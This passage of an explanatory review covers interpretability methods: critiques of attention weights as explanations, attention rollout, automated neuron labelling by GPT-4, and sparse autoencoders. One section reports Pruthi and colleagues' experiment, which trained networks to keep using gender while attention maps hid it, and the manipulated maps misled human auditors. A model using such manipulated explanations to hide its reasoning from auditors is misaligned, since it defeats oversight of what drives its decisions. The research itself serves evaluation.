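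Jain and Wallace then asked whether different weights would have led to a different prediction. They shuffled the weights 100 times for each text, keeping the rest of the network fixed, and the output often barely changed. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing a classifier's output by no more than 0.01. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative weights highlighted "was", but the prediction was effectively the same. They argued that the two words could not both be responsible for it. Hospital notes about diabetes were an exception. When the network predicted the disease, altering the weights did change the output, probably because a few words in the notes were strong evidence.

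Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, held attention to an easier standard. They tested only whether the weights ranked the vectors entering the attention layer by importance, ignoring how those vectors related to the original words. They set a weight to zero, rescaled the others to add up to one, and checked whether the classifier changed its decision. In networks that usually averaged ten or fewer sentences, they erased either the largest weight or a random one. In about 84% to 90% of texts, depending on the dataset, neither erasure changed the decision. Erasing the largest weight usually had the bigger effect.

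This doesn't by itself prove the weights wrong, because a question about sport may mention sport in several sentences, any of which would be enough for the decision. Serrano and Smith therefore also erased weights in ranked order until the decision changed, which should take few erasures if the ranking is good. They compared the order given by the weights with the order given by gradients with respect to those weights. In every network with an encoder, the gradient order needed fewer erasures on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention order did. They concluded that attention predicts importance only "noisily".

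### A stricter adversary

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations but objected to how Jain and Wallace had obtained the alternative weights. A network's attention component is trained together with its other parts, but Jain and Wallace had replaced it with weights that no trained network had produced. They had also searched for alternative weights separately for each text. The film reviews in their data average 179 words and the classifier outputs a single number, so many different weightings of the words give the same result. Wiegreffe and Pinter added that attention may offer *an* explanation without being the only one.

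Wiegreffe and Pinter also tested whether the networks needed attention at all, by fixing every weight to the same value and retraining. On two news datasets this hardly lowered the F1 score, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect. Shuffling the weights shows little about a network that would do well with any weights, so they dropped both datasets. They then retrained the original design from eight random starting points to see how much the weights vary from run to run. On short film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), the weights were fairly stable. On hospital notes of patients without diabetes, they varied so much that the differences Jain and Wallace had found looked less remarkable.

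Their replacement for the search was a complete second network, trained on the whole dataset to copy the first one's predictions with different weights. It minimised

TVD(ŷ_a, ŷ_b) − λ · KL(α_a ‖ α_b)

where TVD is the distance between the two networks' predictions, KL measures how far apart their weights are, and λ sets how much the second part counts. On the longer IMDb film reviews, this adversary kept an F1 score of 0.905 while its weights differed from the originals by 0.615, on a scale where 0.69 means no overlap. On the diabetes notes, a similar difference of 0.646 reduced the F1 score from about 0.78 to 0.69. Misleading weights were therefore possible, but for some tasks they had a cost.

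Finally, Wiegreffe and Pinter gave each set of weights to a simpler network that processes words separately, and trained it with those weights fixed. The table shows the F1 scores:

| Dataset | Original network, learned weights | Original network, equal weights | Simple network, equal weights | Simple network, learned weights | Simple network, adversary's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
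| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| IMDb | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

The learned weights helped the simple network on every dataset, and the adversary's weights did much worse on all but one. This is good evidence that training puts weight on informative words, but weaker evidence of faithfulness, because a person who knew the task could also highlight informative words without knowing anything about the original network.

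The adversary is also weaker evidence against faithfulness than it first appears, because it is a different network and may reach the same predictions in a different way. In that case, both sets of weights could be accurate. The adversary counts against the original weights only if networks with the same predictions use the same reasoning process, which is one of the assumptions that Jacovi and Goldberg identified behind faithfulness tests. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that the answer depends on whether a researcher wants plausible or faithful explanations. They thought the results did not invalidate work that offered attention as a plausible rationale, but should concern anyone looking for one true account of a decision.

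### Training a network to hide what it uses

Some people have a reason to want misleading weights. A company might have to show a regulator that its hiring software ignores gender, and researchers had already used attention to audit such software. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, tested how easily the company could cheat. They added a penalty to the training objective:

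R = −λ · log(1 − w)

where w is the total weight on a list of forbidden words. With λ = 1, the penalty is 0.69 if half the weight falls on those words and 0.01 if only 1% does.

One task was to tell surgeons from other physicians using short biographies. Pruthi and colleagues removed most of the female surgeons and male physicians from the data so that gender became a useful clue. An ordinary BiLSTM network was right 96.4% of the time and put 50.3% of its attention weight on words such as "she" and "Mr". Training with the penalty cut the weight on those words to 0.08% but left accuracy unchanged. The network scored only 93.3% without access to the words, so it was still using them after training with the penalty.

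Hiding the evidence sometimes made models perform worse. On a film-review task, the BiLSTM's accuracy fell from 76.9% to 60.6%, although BERT's did not fall. In English-to-German translation, moving nearly all the attention weight off the matching source words reduced the BLEU score from 24.4 to 20.6.

The networks kept their accuracy in two ways. A BiLSTM can move information from a pronoun into the vectors of neighbouring words before the attention layer. Pruthi and colleagues checked this on a task where pronouns alone determined the answer, and the BiLSTM was still right more than 99% of the time after they set the weights on the pronouns to zero. A simpler network that could not move information between words fell to about 50% in the same test. It had kept its accuracy by learning very large vectors for the pronouns, which made up for their tiny weights, like the second word in the table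 of weights and values above.

They also showed three graduate students biographies highlighted according to the weights and asked whether gender had influenced each prediction. The students answered yes for 66% of the ordinary network's predictions and none of the manipulated network's. They rated the manipulated highlights 2.67 out of 4 for capturing what drove the predictions, close to the 3.00 they gave the ordinary ones. Highlights from a network trained with Wiegreffe and Pinter's penalty scored only 1.00, because most of the weight was on a single uninformative word. Three people are too few to estimate how often manipulated weights would mislead real auditors. But the students mostly accepted the sensible-looking highlights and distrusted the odd-looking ones, although both hid the use of gender.

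The experiment makes attention weights poor evidence when they come from someone with an interest in the result. It does not show that ordinary weights are misleading, because most developers do not train with such a penalty.

### How deeper layers mix the words

A network can also move information between words without being trained to deceive. Each layer of a transformer, starting with the first, mixes information from other positions into each position. A weight in the last layer therefore points to a position that may hold information from the whole sentence.

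Consider an invented two-layer example with the words "key" and "cabinets". After the first layer, the vector at "key" consists of 30% "key" and 70% "cabinets", and the vector at "cabinets" consists of 40% "key" and 60% "cabinets". The second layer then gives a weight of 0.9 to the position of "key" and 0.1 to the other. A heat map of that layer would put 0.9 on "key", but its traced share is

0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.31

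and the other 0.69 comes from "cabinets".

Abnar and Zuidema's *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020) turned this way of tracing shares into a method called attention rollout. Rollout averages each layer's table of weights, W, with an identity matrix, I, giving 0.5W + 0.5I, because each transformer layer also passes on a copy of its input. It then multiplies the tables of all the layers together. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) describes the result as a sum over every path from a word to the final position. A second method, attention flow, treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and computes how much could pass from each word to the end.

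Abnar and Zuidema tested the methods on a six-layer transformer that predicts whether the verb after a phrase such as "the key to the cabinets" will be singular or plural. They measured each word's importance by replacing it with a blank and recording the change in the prediction. Raw attention had a rank correlation with importance of 0.69 in the first layer, −0.11 in the third and 0.29 in the sixth. In the sixth layer, rollout reached 0.71 and flow 0.70. But on a larger pretrained sentiment classifier, no method had a correlation with gradients above 0.14. Rollout still uses only the attention weights, so it ignores the sizes of the value vectors that Kobayashi's group measured.

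Serrano and Smith's results also suggest that mixing is a large part of the problem. When they removed the encoder, so that the attention layer averaged separate words, the weights ranked importance about as well as gradients did, or better. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) reports that input words mix heavily inside a transformer, but that most positions can still be matched to their original word, though less reliably in later layers. A weight on "key" in a late layer therefore still partly reflects that word.

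### Attention maps in 2025 and 2026

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined why a language model sometimes uses a word that its instructions forbid. Where failures were most common, the average attention weight on the forbidden word was 0.011 when the model failed and 0.012 when it succeeded, and the weight on "do not" was 0.006 in both cases. These averages do not support the explanation that the model fails because it gives too much weight to the forbidden word and too little to "do not". However, they are taken over heads and layers, so they could hide a few heads that behave differently. The paper calls attention weights a "routing" signal rather than a direct measure of what information the model uses.

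*Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) compared five kinds of message meant to help a struggling model. The kind that received the most attention had no effect on how often the model gave up, and the only kind that had an effect ranked third in attention. That comparison used 36 matched cases and one layer.

Other researchers still offer attention weights as explanations. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) predicts which laws apply to a court case and presents the most heavily weighted sentences as reasons. It cites the 2019 dispute and sides with Wiegreffe and Pinter. It also removes those sentences and checks whether the predictions change. A change would be evidence that the model relied on them, provided that removing other sentences changes the predictions less.

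Attention maps are also common for vision transformers, which cut an image into square patches and treat each patch like a word. Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (*There is More to Attention*, 2025) thought rollout maps were noisy because they average heads that do different things. Their method traces each head separately and keeps only weights well above that head's average. A second version also multiplies the weights by gradients for a chosen class.

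They scored the maps for faithfulness by deleting image patches, and for plausibility by comparing the maps with where people looked. One set of comparisons used 284 photographs of Mexican buildings, with eye movements recorded while people identified the architectural style. Another used 1,000 everyday scenes on which people had pointed with a mouse. The main competing method was AttnLRP, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation for transformers.

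| | Ayyar's class-specific method | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion score, ImageNet photographs | 8.33 | 8.69 |
| Deletion score, buildings | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Match with gaze, buildings (0.5 is chance) | 0.807 | 0.615 |
| Match with pointing, everyday scenes (0.5 is chance) | 0.610 | 0.494 |

On the buildings, AttnLRP's deletion score was almost as good as that of Ayyar and colleagues' method, but its maps matched human gaze far less well. Someone choosing by gaze would therefore reject AttnLRP despite the near tie on deletion. Ayyar and colleagues also remark that AttnLRP's maps have a checkerboard pattern and are harder to interpret. The near tie depends on the measure, since a test that adds patches back one by one clearly favoured their method (0.878 against 0.552).

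Gaze scores have the same weakness as other comparisons with human marks. Training can also make attention resemble gaze, and Pruthi's group mentions earlier work that trained attention weights to follow people's eye movements. The match could also come from the photographs, because people tend to look near the centre of a picture, where photographers often put the subject. Ayyar and colleagues included in their deletion tests a map with a single central spot, made without using the network. On ImageNet it scored 1.26, compared with 0.02 for a random map. They did not score that map against gaze, so it is unclear how much of the 0.807 a central spot would achieve.

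### Uses that remain

*Order in the Court* (2021), a comparison of explanation methods, reports that Bastings and Filippova questioned why researchers care whether attention is faithful when saliency methods already exist. One reason is computing time. In Ayyar's tests, the version without gradients took 0.012 seconds per image and AttnLRP took 0.09. Saliency methods also have faults, as guided backpropagation showed, so a second source of evidence is useful.

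Attention weights are most reliable as explanations when the question is where a head gets its information, because their function in the network is to determine that. Even then, the sizes of the vectors matter. Kobayashi's group used a German-to-English translation network to match each English word to its German counterpart, and compared the results with alignments made by people. Weights multiplied by vector sizes gave more accurate alignments than weights alone. The results also depended on the layer. When the network had just received "a" as input and was about to output "student", earlier layers pointed to "ein" and later ones to "Schüler". Human alignments are a fair standard here because the aim is to match words between two languages, which people can do correctly without knowing how the network works.

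Attention weights can also roughly rank words by importance in simple models that attend directly to separate words, unless those models were trained to hide which words they rely on. In deeper networks, the weights can suggest which words or image patches to delete first, but the evidence of importance is then the effect of the deletion.

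## Written labels for neurons

A neuron label is a short description of what makes one neuron active, such as "days of the week". Unlike saliency maps and attention weights, which show what mattered for a particular input, a label should hold for every input. Researchers used to write labels by hand, which is too slow for a network with hundreds of thousands of neurons. In 2023 OpenAI used GPT-4 to label the neurons of an older language model. Most of the labels scored poorly on OpenAI's own test, and a later test showed that even high-scoring labels covered only about half of what activated their neurons.

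### How a neuron gets a label

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Run the network on a large collection of text and record the neuron's activation at each token (a word or part of a word).
2. Pick out the excerpts with the highest activations, known as the top-activating examples.
3. Ask a person or a language model to write a short label that fits them.
4. Score the label.

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) automated the last two steps and labelled 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. They ran the network on 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens and showed GPT-4 the five excerpts that activated each neuron most strongly, according to *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023).

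Their simulation score measures how well a label predicts the neuron. A second model, called the simulator (also GPT-4), reads the label and some new text and guesses the activation at every token. The score is the correlation between the real activations a and the guesses s:

score = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) / √(Σ(aᵢ − ā)² · Σ(sᵢ − s̄)²)

Here ā and s̄ are the averages. Perfect guesses score 1, and guesses unrelated to the neuron score about 0. Suppose a neuron labelled "fruit" has activations of 0, 0, 8, 0 and 2 on the words "I bought mangoes and cloth", and the simulator guesses 0, 0, 10, 0 and 0. The score is 0.97, although the label accounts for only one of the two active words. Correlation depends mostly on the strong activations, so a label can miss many weak ones without lowering the score much.

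Bills and colleagues also had a stricter score based on an intervention, which Atkinson and Feucht (2024) explain in their course notes, *Automated Interpretability*. The intervention replaces the neuron's real activations with the simulator's guesses. If the label is good, this should change the network's output much less than replacing the activations with their average would. The stricter score takes far more computing, so Bills and colleagues mostly used the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

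### Most labels scored poorly

In a shorter announcement with the same title, OpenAI reported that over 1,000 labels scored at least 0.8, but that the "vast majority" scored poorly. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), who tested the labels in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, put the number at about 1,700, or 0.6% of the total. Labels for neurons in layer 10 averaged only 0.147, even though the test text included excerpts with high activations. Scores also fell sharply when Bills and colleagues labelled neurons in larger networks.

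OpenAI published every label with its score and called the labels imperfect. It also warned that a neuron might respond to several unrelated concepts, or to one that people have no word for. The labels described which inputs activated a neuron but not how the neuron affected the output. Because they described only a correlation, even a high-scoring label could fail on unfamiliar text.

People who read the labels judged them more favourably. Five researchers in Lee's group compared GPT-4's labels with displays of the neurons' activations, without knowing which version of the instructions had produced each label. They gave the labels from OpenAI's original instructions an average of 4.37 out of 5. Yet when Lee and colleagues ran the simulation test on neurons chosen in the same way, labels from those instructions averaged only 0.23. The two scales are not directly comparable, and the simulator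 was GPT-3.5, which may have predicted activations poorly even from good labels. Still, a reader who saw only the ratings would think the labels needed little improvement.

Human ratings still have some value. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024), people rated how well 81 labels matched particular excerpts, and their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.60 with simulation scores. People could often tell a better label from a worse one, though they tended to rate both generously.

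### Why top examples flatter a label

Suppose a neuron fires on 1,000 of the tokens in a collection of text. Its label fits 400 tokens, and 100 tokens are in both groups:

| | Label fits | Label does not fit |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron fires | 100 | 900 |
| Neuron is silent | 300 | All other tokens |

If a neuron fires on 1,000 tokens and its label fits 400 tokens, with 100 tokens in both groups, the label's precision is 100/400 = 25%. This is the share of tokens fitting the label on which the neuron fires. Recall is the share of the neuron's firings that the label covers, which is 100/1,000 = 10%. But if the 100 shared tokens have the strongest activations, a researcher who reads the top 20 examples will find that they all fit the label.

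Scoring the label on more of the neuron's top-activating excerpts would not reveal tokens that fit the label but leave the neuron silent. Bills and colleagues therefore used a test called top-and-random, which mixes five excerpts with high activations and five random ones. Random excerpts can still easily miss such tokens. If a collection has a million tokens and 300 of them fit the label but leave the neuron silent, five random excerpts of 64 tokens each have only about a 9% chance of including any of the 300.

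Huang's group made the same argument with a neuron that fires only on "2000" but is labelled "years 2000 and 2001". If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", five random excerpts have about a 0.5% chance of exposing the error. The label would usually get a perfect score even though half of it is wrong.

Researchers include top examples because most neurons are rarely active, so a random sample may contain almost nothing to predict. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) still includes them, using GPT-4o to check each label against 10 top examples and 15 random ones.

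### One neuron, several clear meanings

A label can also depend on which texts the researcher searched, as Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). They gave BERT about 625,000 sentences from four collections and looked at the ten sentences in each collection that most activated a given neuron in the last layer.

In text from the question-and-answer site Quora, the sentences that activated neuron 221 most strongly were questions about the meaning of songs. In a set of Wikipedia passages, they were descriptions of historical events that began with a date. In a collection of novels, they described characters taking things out of briefcases and pockets. Each group of sentences fit a clear label, but the three labels had nothing in common.

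To measure how common this was, annotators looked for a pattern in sets of ten sentences. They knew which collection the sentences came from, but not how the researchers had chosen them. Two people judged each set:

| How the ten sentences were chosen | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Top examples for a neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Top examples for a random direction | 33 | 82% |
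| At random | 29 | 14% |

A random direction is a randomly weighted mixture of all the neurons. These mixtures looked as meaningful as real neurons, so a clear pattern in a neuron's top examples does not show that the neuron is a meaningful unit of the network. The annotators found an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron across the four collections.

Bolukbasi and colleagues offer three reasons for the illusion. Each collection occupies its own region of BERT's activation space, so searching in the same direction finds different kinds of sentence in each collection. Within a region, BERT puts similar sentences close together, so the sentences farthest out in any direction often resemble one another. People also find patterns too readily. Some annotators reported patterns far more often than others, and the annotators disagreed about 38% of the random sets.

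The experiment still found consistent links between some of BERT's neurons and particular words. For about 1.6% of the pairs of a neuron and a word, sentences containing the word became steadily more or less common as the neuron's activation rose, in the same direction in all four collections. This is far more than chance would produce. A top-ten list can easily hide such a trend, because sentences at the extreme tend to share other things too. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing any interpretation on several datasets.

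### Testing GPT-4's best labels

Huang and colleagues tested 300 labels drawn at random from those with a simulation score of at least 0.8. To find false predictions, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted each label and put them into sentences. To find omissions, they searched a large body of text for tokens that activated the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether these fitted the label. They checked the test sentences by hand and removed wrong or ambiguous ones.

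The average precision was 0.64, meaning that a neuron did not activate on about a third of the words its label covered. The average recall was 0.50, so about half of the tokens that did activate a neuron were outside its label. One neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia.

The labels contained real information. When Huang and colleagues paired them with the wrong neurons, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.56 to 0.00. The test was also strict. It counted any activation above zero as firing, whereas OpenAI had said only that a label scoring 0.8 accounts for most of a neuron's strongest activity. But a person reading the label "days of the week" would expect the neuron to fire on "Thursday", and it does not.

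Their second test was an intervention. GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2023 is" with "2024". If certain neurons carry the year, then giving them the activations they had on "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to "2001". Huang and colleagues ran this kind of test on tasks involving numbers, verb tenses and capital cities. For each task, they chose the neurons whose labels about the relevant concept scored highest, then swapped those neurons' activations between two prompts.

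On most tasks, choosing neurons by their labels worked about as well as choosing them at random, though labels about numbers did better. A simpler method, which chose neurons whose activations tracked the relevant words, did much better on every task. The labels therefore often failed to identify useful neurons that were present.

Vague wording also makes some labels hard to prove wrong, and a reader can easily take them to fit whatever the neuron does. More than 30% of OpenAI's labels contain the phrase "related to". Huang and colleagues ask whether the label "mentions of pizza and related food items" covers all Italian food, the ingredients of pizza, or both. Huang and colleagues suggest that a formal language, such as a programming language, might be a better medium.

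### Wider samples and detection scoring

Paulo and colleagues tried to fix the sampling problem. They worked mainly with sparse autoencoder features, which are learned directions in a network's activations, but their method also works for neurons. They divided a feature's activations into ten bands, from weak to strong, and showed the labelling model examples from every band instead of only the strongest ones.

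They also replaced simulation with two simpler tests. In detection, a model reads the label and some excerpts and decides which excerpts activate the feature. In fuzzing, the model sees excerpts with certain tokens marked and decides whether the marks are in the right places. Both tests used 100 activating excerpts, ten from each band, and 100 others, so guessing scores about 0.5. The tests cost at most a fifth as much as simulation.

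| Source of the label | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Another feature, chosen at random | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Top examples only | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| All bands of activation | 0.77 | 0.74 |

Wider sampling improved the typical label only slightly, but it changed the scores of some labels a lot. One feature's top examples were all about buffers, meaning things that separate or protect. The wider sample also included "buff" and "Buffy", the television character, and the detection score rose from 0.74 to 0.93 with the new label. For another feature, the top examples were clearly about food, but the wider sample led the model to write a vague label about prepositions and articles. That label scored only 0.54, compared with 0.89 for the one based on top examples.

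Detection can miss labels that are too broad. EleutherAI, a research group, describes a feature that is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" is too broad, but few random excerpts contain "stop", so a detection test would rarely expose this. *Semantic Regexes* (2025), which writes labels in a structured language, notes that detection and fuzzing favour slightly broad labels. Another test penalises labels that are too broad by having a model write new text to fit the label and checking whether the text activates the feature. Using both kinds of test checks for labels that are too narrow as well as too broad.

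### A bad label or a neuron that has no good one

A label can score low because it is wrong, even though a better short description exists. This was true of some of OpenAI's labels. Scores rose when GPT-4 looked for counterexamples to its labels and revised them, and people still wrote better labels than GPT-4.

It can also mean that the neuron has no short, true description. A neuron that responds to legal terms, French verbs and the letter q may do something useful in combination with others, but no short phrase will cover it. Huang's intervention results fit this possibility. Swapping a single neuron did not change the answer as predicted on any task, and the effects that did appear came from hundreds of neurons at a time.

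One way to tell the two faults apart is to change the labeller and keep the unit the same. When Paulo and colleagues compared labels for autoencoder features written by Claude, by a large Llama model and by a person, the detection scores were 0.75, 0.74 and 0.74. A better writer would probably not have helped much there. They also used their labelling method on different kinds of unit:

| Units | Fuzzing | Detection |
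|---|---|---|
| Neurons in Llama 3.1 8B | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Neurons in Gemma 2 9B | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Autoencoder features in Llama 3.1 8B | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Autoencoder features in Gemma 2 9B | 0.76 | 0.74 |

Labels for the Llama neurons scored barely above a random label, even though the same method did much better on features of the same network. This suggests that many neurons are hard to describe briefly, but doesn't prove it, because the test treats activity as on or off, which suits features that are usually zero. Paulo and colleagues reduced this difference between neurons and features by counting only the 32 most active neurons at each token as active.

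The labelling procedure produces a short phrase whether a neuron has one clear role or its activations merely include a few similar examples. The instructions ask the model for a "short and concise" description and tell it that it need not mention uninformative examples. This is sensible for getting readable labels, but it also hides the difference between the two kinds of neuron.

Another solution is to look for units that are easier to label. Bills and colleagues started with random mixtures of neurons in layer 10, had GPT-4 label them, and adjusted each mixture until its activations better matched the label. After several rounds, the average score was 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. The labels predicted the mixtures well, but the mixtures had been fitted to the labels, so a high score could not establish that GPT-2 XL used those mixtures. Heap, Lawson and colleagues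 (2025) found that even features from random networks can score well (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*).

### Labels for what a neuron does

A neuron's role includes both the inputs that activate it and its effect on the model's output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a feature that is active on sentences about business competition and makes words about war more likely. Someone who knows both facts can work out that the feature helps produce phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

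They tried two ways of labelling a feature by its effect on the network's output. The first multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix that the network uses to turn its final activations into a score for each token. The tokens with the highest and lowest results show what the feature promotes and suppresses. The second amplifies the feature on 32 random prompts and lists the tokens whose scores change most. A language model then summarises the tokens from each method as a label.

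The researchers tested each label against the feature's inputs and its outputs. For the input test, a model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature if the label was right and five that should not. The label passed if the first group had the higher average activation. For the output test, the researchers amplified the feature while the network wrote some text, then did the same with two random features. A judge model picked which of the three texts matched the label, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

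Labels from top examples usually did better on the input test, and labels from the output side did better on the output test, with gaps of up to 30 percentage points. For Gemma 2, combining the methods scored 6 to 10 points higher than the best single method on both tests. But even good methods reached only about 45% to 50% on the output test for neurons and features in the network's MLP layers, the type of layer OpenAI had labelled.

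One set of neuron labels was made by generating several candidates for each neuron and keeping the one with the best simulation score. This selection gave the best results of any labels on the input test, but output-based labels still did better on the output test, which covers effects that the simulation score does not measure.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also examined features that researchers had classed as "dead" because no text in a dataset activated them. Using output-based labels and word lists, they found inputs that activated 62% of such features in the network's residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its result. Here too, the choice of dataset had misled researchers. However, 73% of the features they activated responded to a prompt with just a start marker and one token, which is unlike ordinary text.

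### Language models as labellers and judges

Language models now write most labels and do much of the checking. On Neuronpedia, a public website that collects labels, the explanation displayed for one neuron in GPT-2 Small is GPT-4-turbo's statement that there was "not enough information" to determine the behaviour of "neuron 4". Such an obvious error does little harm, but readers can't tell from the wording alone when a fluent label is wrong.

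Scores also depend on which model is the judge. In Paulo's tests, a small Llama model gave a typical fuzzing score of 0.70, while a larger one gave 0.76. Simulation scores changed too. Differences between scores from different studies can therefore come from the judges as well as the labels.

Researchers sometimes treat machine-written labels as the correct answers. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), GPT-4.1-mini judged descriptions of features by their similarity to the labels on Neuronpedia, and was instructed to choose the highest mark when unsure between the top two. A description that repeated a label's mistake could score higher than a more accurate one that differed from the label. Lee and colleagues used a similar test in 2023, but mostly limited it to neurons whose existing labels had high simulation scores.

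High scores are only a rough guide to whether a label is useful. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 sparse autoencoders and ranked them by average label score and by how well people could use their features to steer a model's writing. The two rankings were weakly correlated, with a Kendall's τ of 0.30. When they selected the features best suited to steering, the correlation fell to about zero.

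When labels don't match what features were selected for, it can be hard to tell why. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (November 2026), for example, examined features that a selection rule had linked to four criteria for judging summaries. Neuronpedia had labels for 113 of them, all written by one small model from top-activating examples. Most of the labels had nothing to do with the criteria, and the largest identifiable group described numbers. The small model may have missed what the features do. But the network had to give each summary a numerical score, so some features may really have responded to numbers. Changing a summary's quality while keeping its score the same, and then the reverse, would help to separate the two explanations.

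## Features from sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites the activations of a larger network as a sum of a few entries from a big learned dictionary. Each entry, called a feature, is a direction in activation space, so it can combine many neurons. SAEs became popular in 2023 because their features were much easier to label than single neurons. Later tests found that an SAE can score almost as well when the network it describes has random weights, or when its own dictionary stays fairly close to random. In 2026 several groups returned to studying neurons and found them more readable than proponents of SAEs had assumed.

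### Why researchers gave up on neurons

A polysemantic neuron responds to several things that seem unrelated. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in the image classifier Inception v1 that responded to cats' faces and the fronts of cars, and one in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Someone who sees such a neuron fire cannot tell which of these activated it.

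The usual explanation for why single neurons respond to several unrelated concepts was superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. It can do this by giving each concept its own combination of neurons, as long as only a few concepts come up at a time. If the hypothesis is right, single neurons are the wrong units to label, and researchers first have to work out which combinations the network uses.

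Bricken and colleagues had hoped to avoid the problem by training networks whose neurons each had one meaning. They gave up on this, and a toy example shows why. Suppose a network has one neuron, which is either on or off, and must predict which of four equally likely tokens comes next. If the neuron fires only for token A, the network can predict A with certainty but must split its probability evenly among the other three tokens, so its average loss is ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the network always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Training favours the ambiguous neuron because it gives the lower loss.

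### How an SAE works

An SAE has two parts. The encoder takes an activation vector x and computes how active each feature is:

f = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)

The decoder then tries to rebuild x from the active features:

x̂ = b_d + Σ_i f_i d_i

Here d_i is the direction of feature i, a vector of length 1. W_e holds the encoder's weights, and b_d and b_e are learned offsets. Because of the ReLU, a feature can be completely inactive. Training minimises

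L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i f_i

which is the squared reconstruction error plus λ times the sum of the feature activations.

Suppose a network has two neurons with activations x = (3, 4), and an SAE has zero offsets and a dictionary containing the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The SAE can rebuild x exactly with 3 of the first feature and 4 of the second, or with 5 of the third alone. The sparsity penalty is 7λ for the pair and 5λ for the single feature, so training pushes the SAE towards using the third feature alone.

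Raising λ makes the SAE sparser but less accurate. With only the third feature active, the loss is (5 − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = 5 − λ/2. At λ = 1, the activation is 4.5 and the squared error is 0.25. At λ = 4, the activation drops to 3 and the error rises to 4. At λ = 10, the feature switches off and the SAE rebuilds nothing. Some newer designs drop the penalty and allow a fixed number of active features, such as 32 per token.

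Bricken's group trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from a one-layer language model with 512 neurons. The dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 features, and the researchers studied one with 4,096 in detail.

### Where readability comes in

The loss doesn't reward an SAE for finding features that people can understand, or features that the larger network uses. Researchers rely on sparsity to produce both. Bricken and colleagues gave reasons for expecting this: many natural variables seem to be sparse, the few features that researchers already understood were sparse, and superposition works only if features are sparse. Sparsity also makes the output easier to read, because a person can go through the handful of features active on a word one by one, and a feature that is rarely active is more likely to have a theme. Wang and colleagues describe the balance between reconstruction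 and sparsity as a way to get human-readable features.

Bricken and colleagues also had to judge whether an SAE had worked, and they spent some time looking for a metric without finding one that satisfied them. They trained on more data partly because it made the features "subjectively 'sharper'" and easier to interpret. They listed three signs of a good dictionary: people can interpret when each feature is active, people can interpret its effects on later layers, and the features together account for much of what the layer does. They took no position on whether networks consist of features or features are a convenient description.

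Human ratings, which measure plausibility rather than faithfulness, made features look far more interpretable than neurons. In Bricken and colleagues' study, the median neuron scored 0 on a rubric that went up to 14, meaning that the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. Bricken and colleagues argued that the typical feature was interpretable. Cammarata's October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, cites the neuron score as part of the evidence that turned the field away from neurons.

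As new SAE designs multiplied, researchers began to rank them with SAEBench, a set of standard tests. One of these tests, the automated interpretability score, is a version of the detection test for labels. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) describes how researchers justify each new design by small gains on such tests, then build on whichever design won. If the tests reward the wrong property, this process will favour designs that have it.

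### SAEs on random networks

If an SAE captures what a network has learned, it should capture less from a network that has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues tested this with Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced each weight matrix with random numbers that had the same mean and variance, then trained new SAEs on the randomized networks. In other versions of the test, they kept the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent each token at the input) or used Pythia's weights from before training.

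They also built a control that should fail. It kept the trained weights but replaced each token's embedding with new random noise every time the token appeared.

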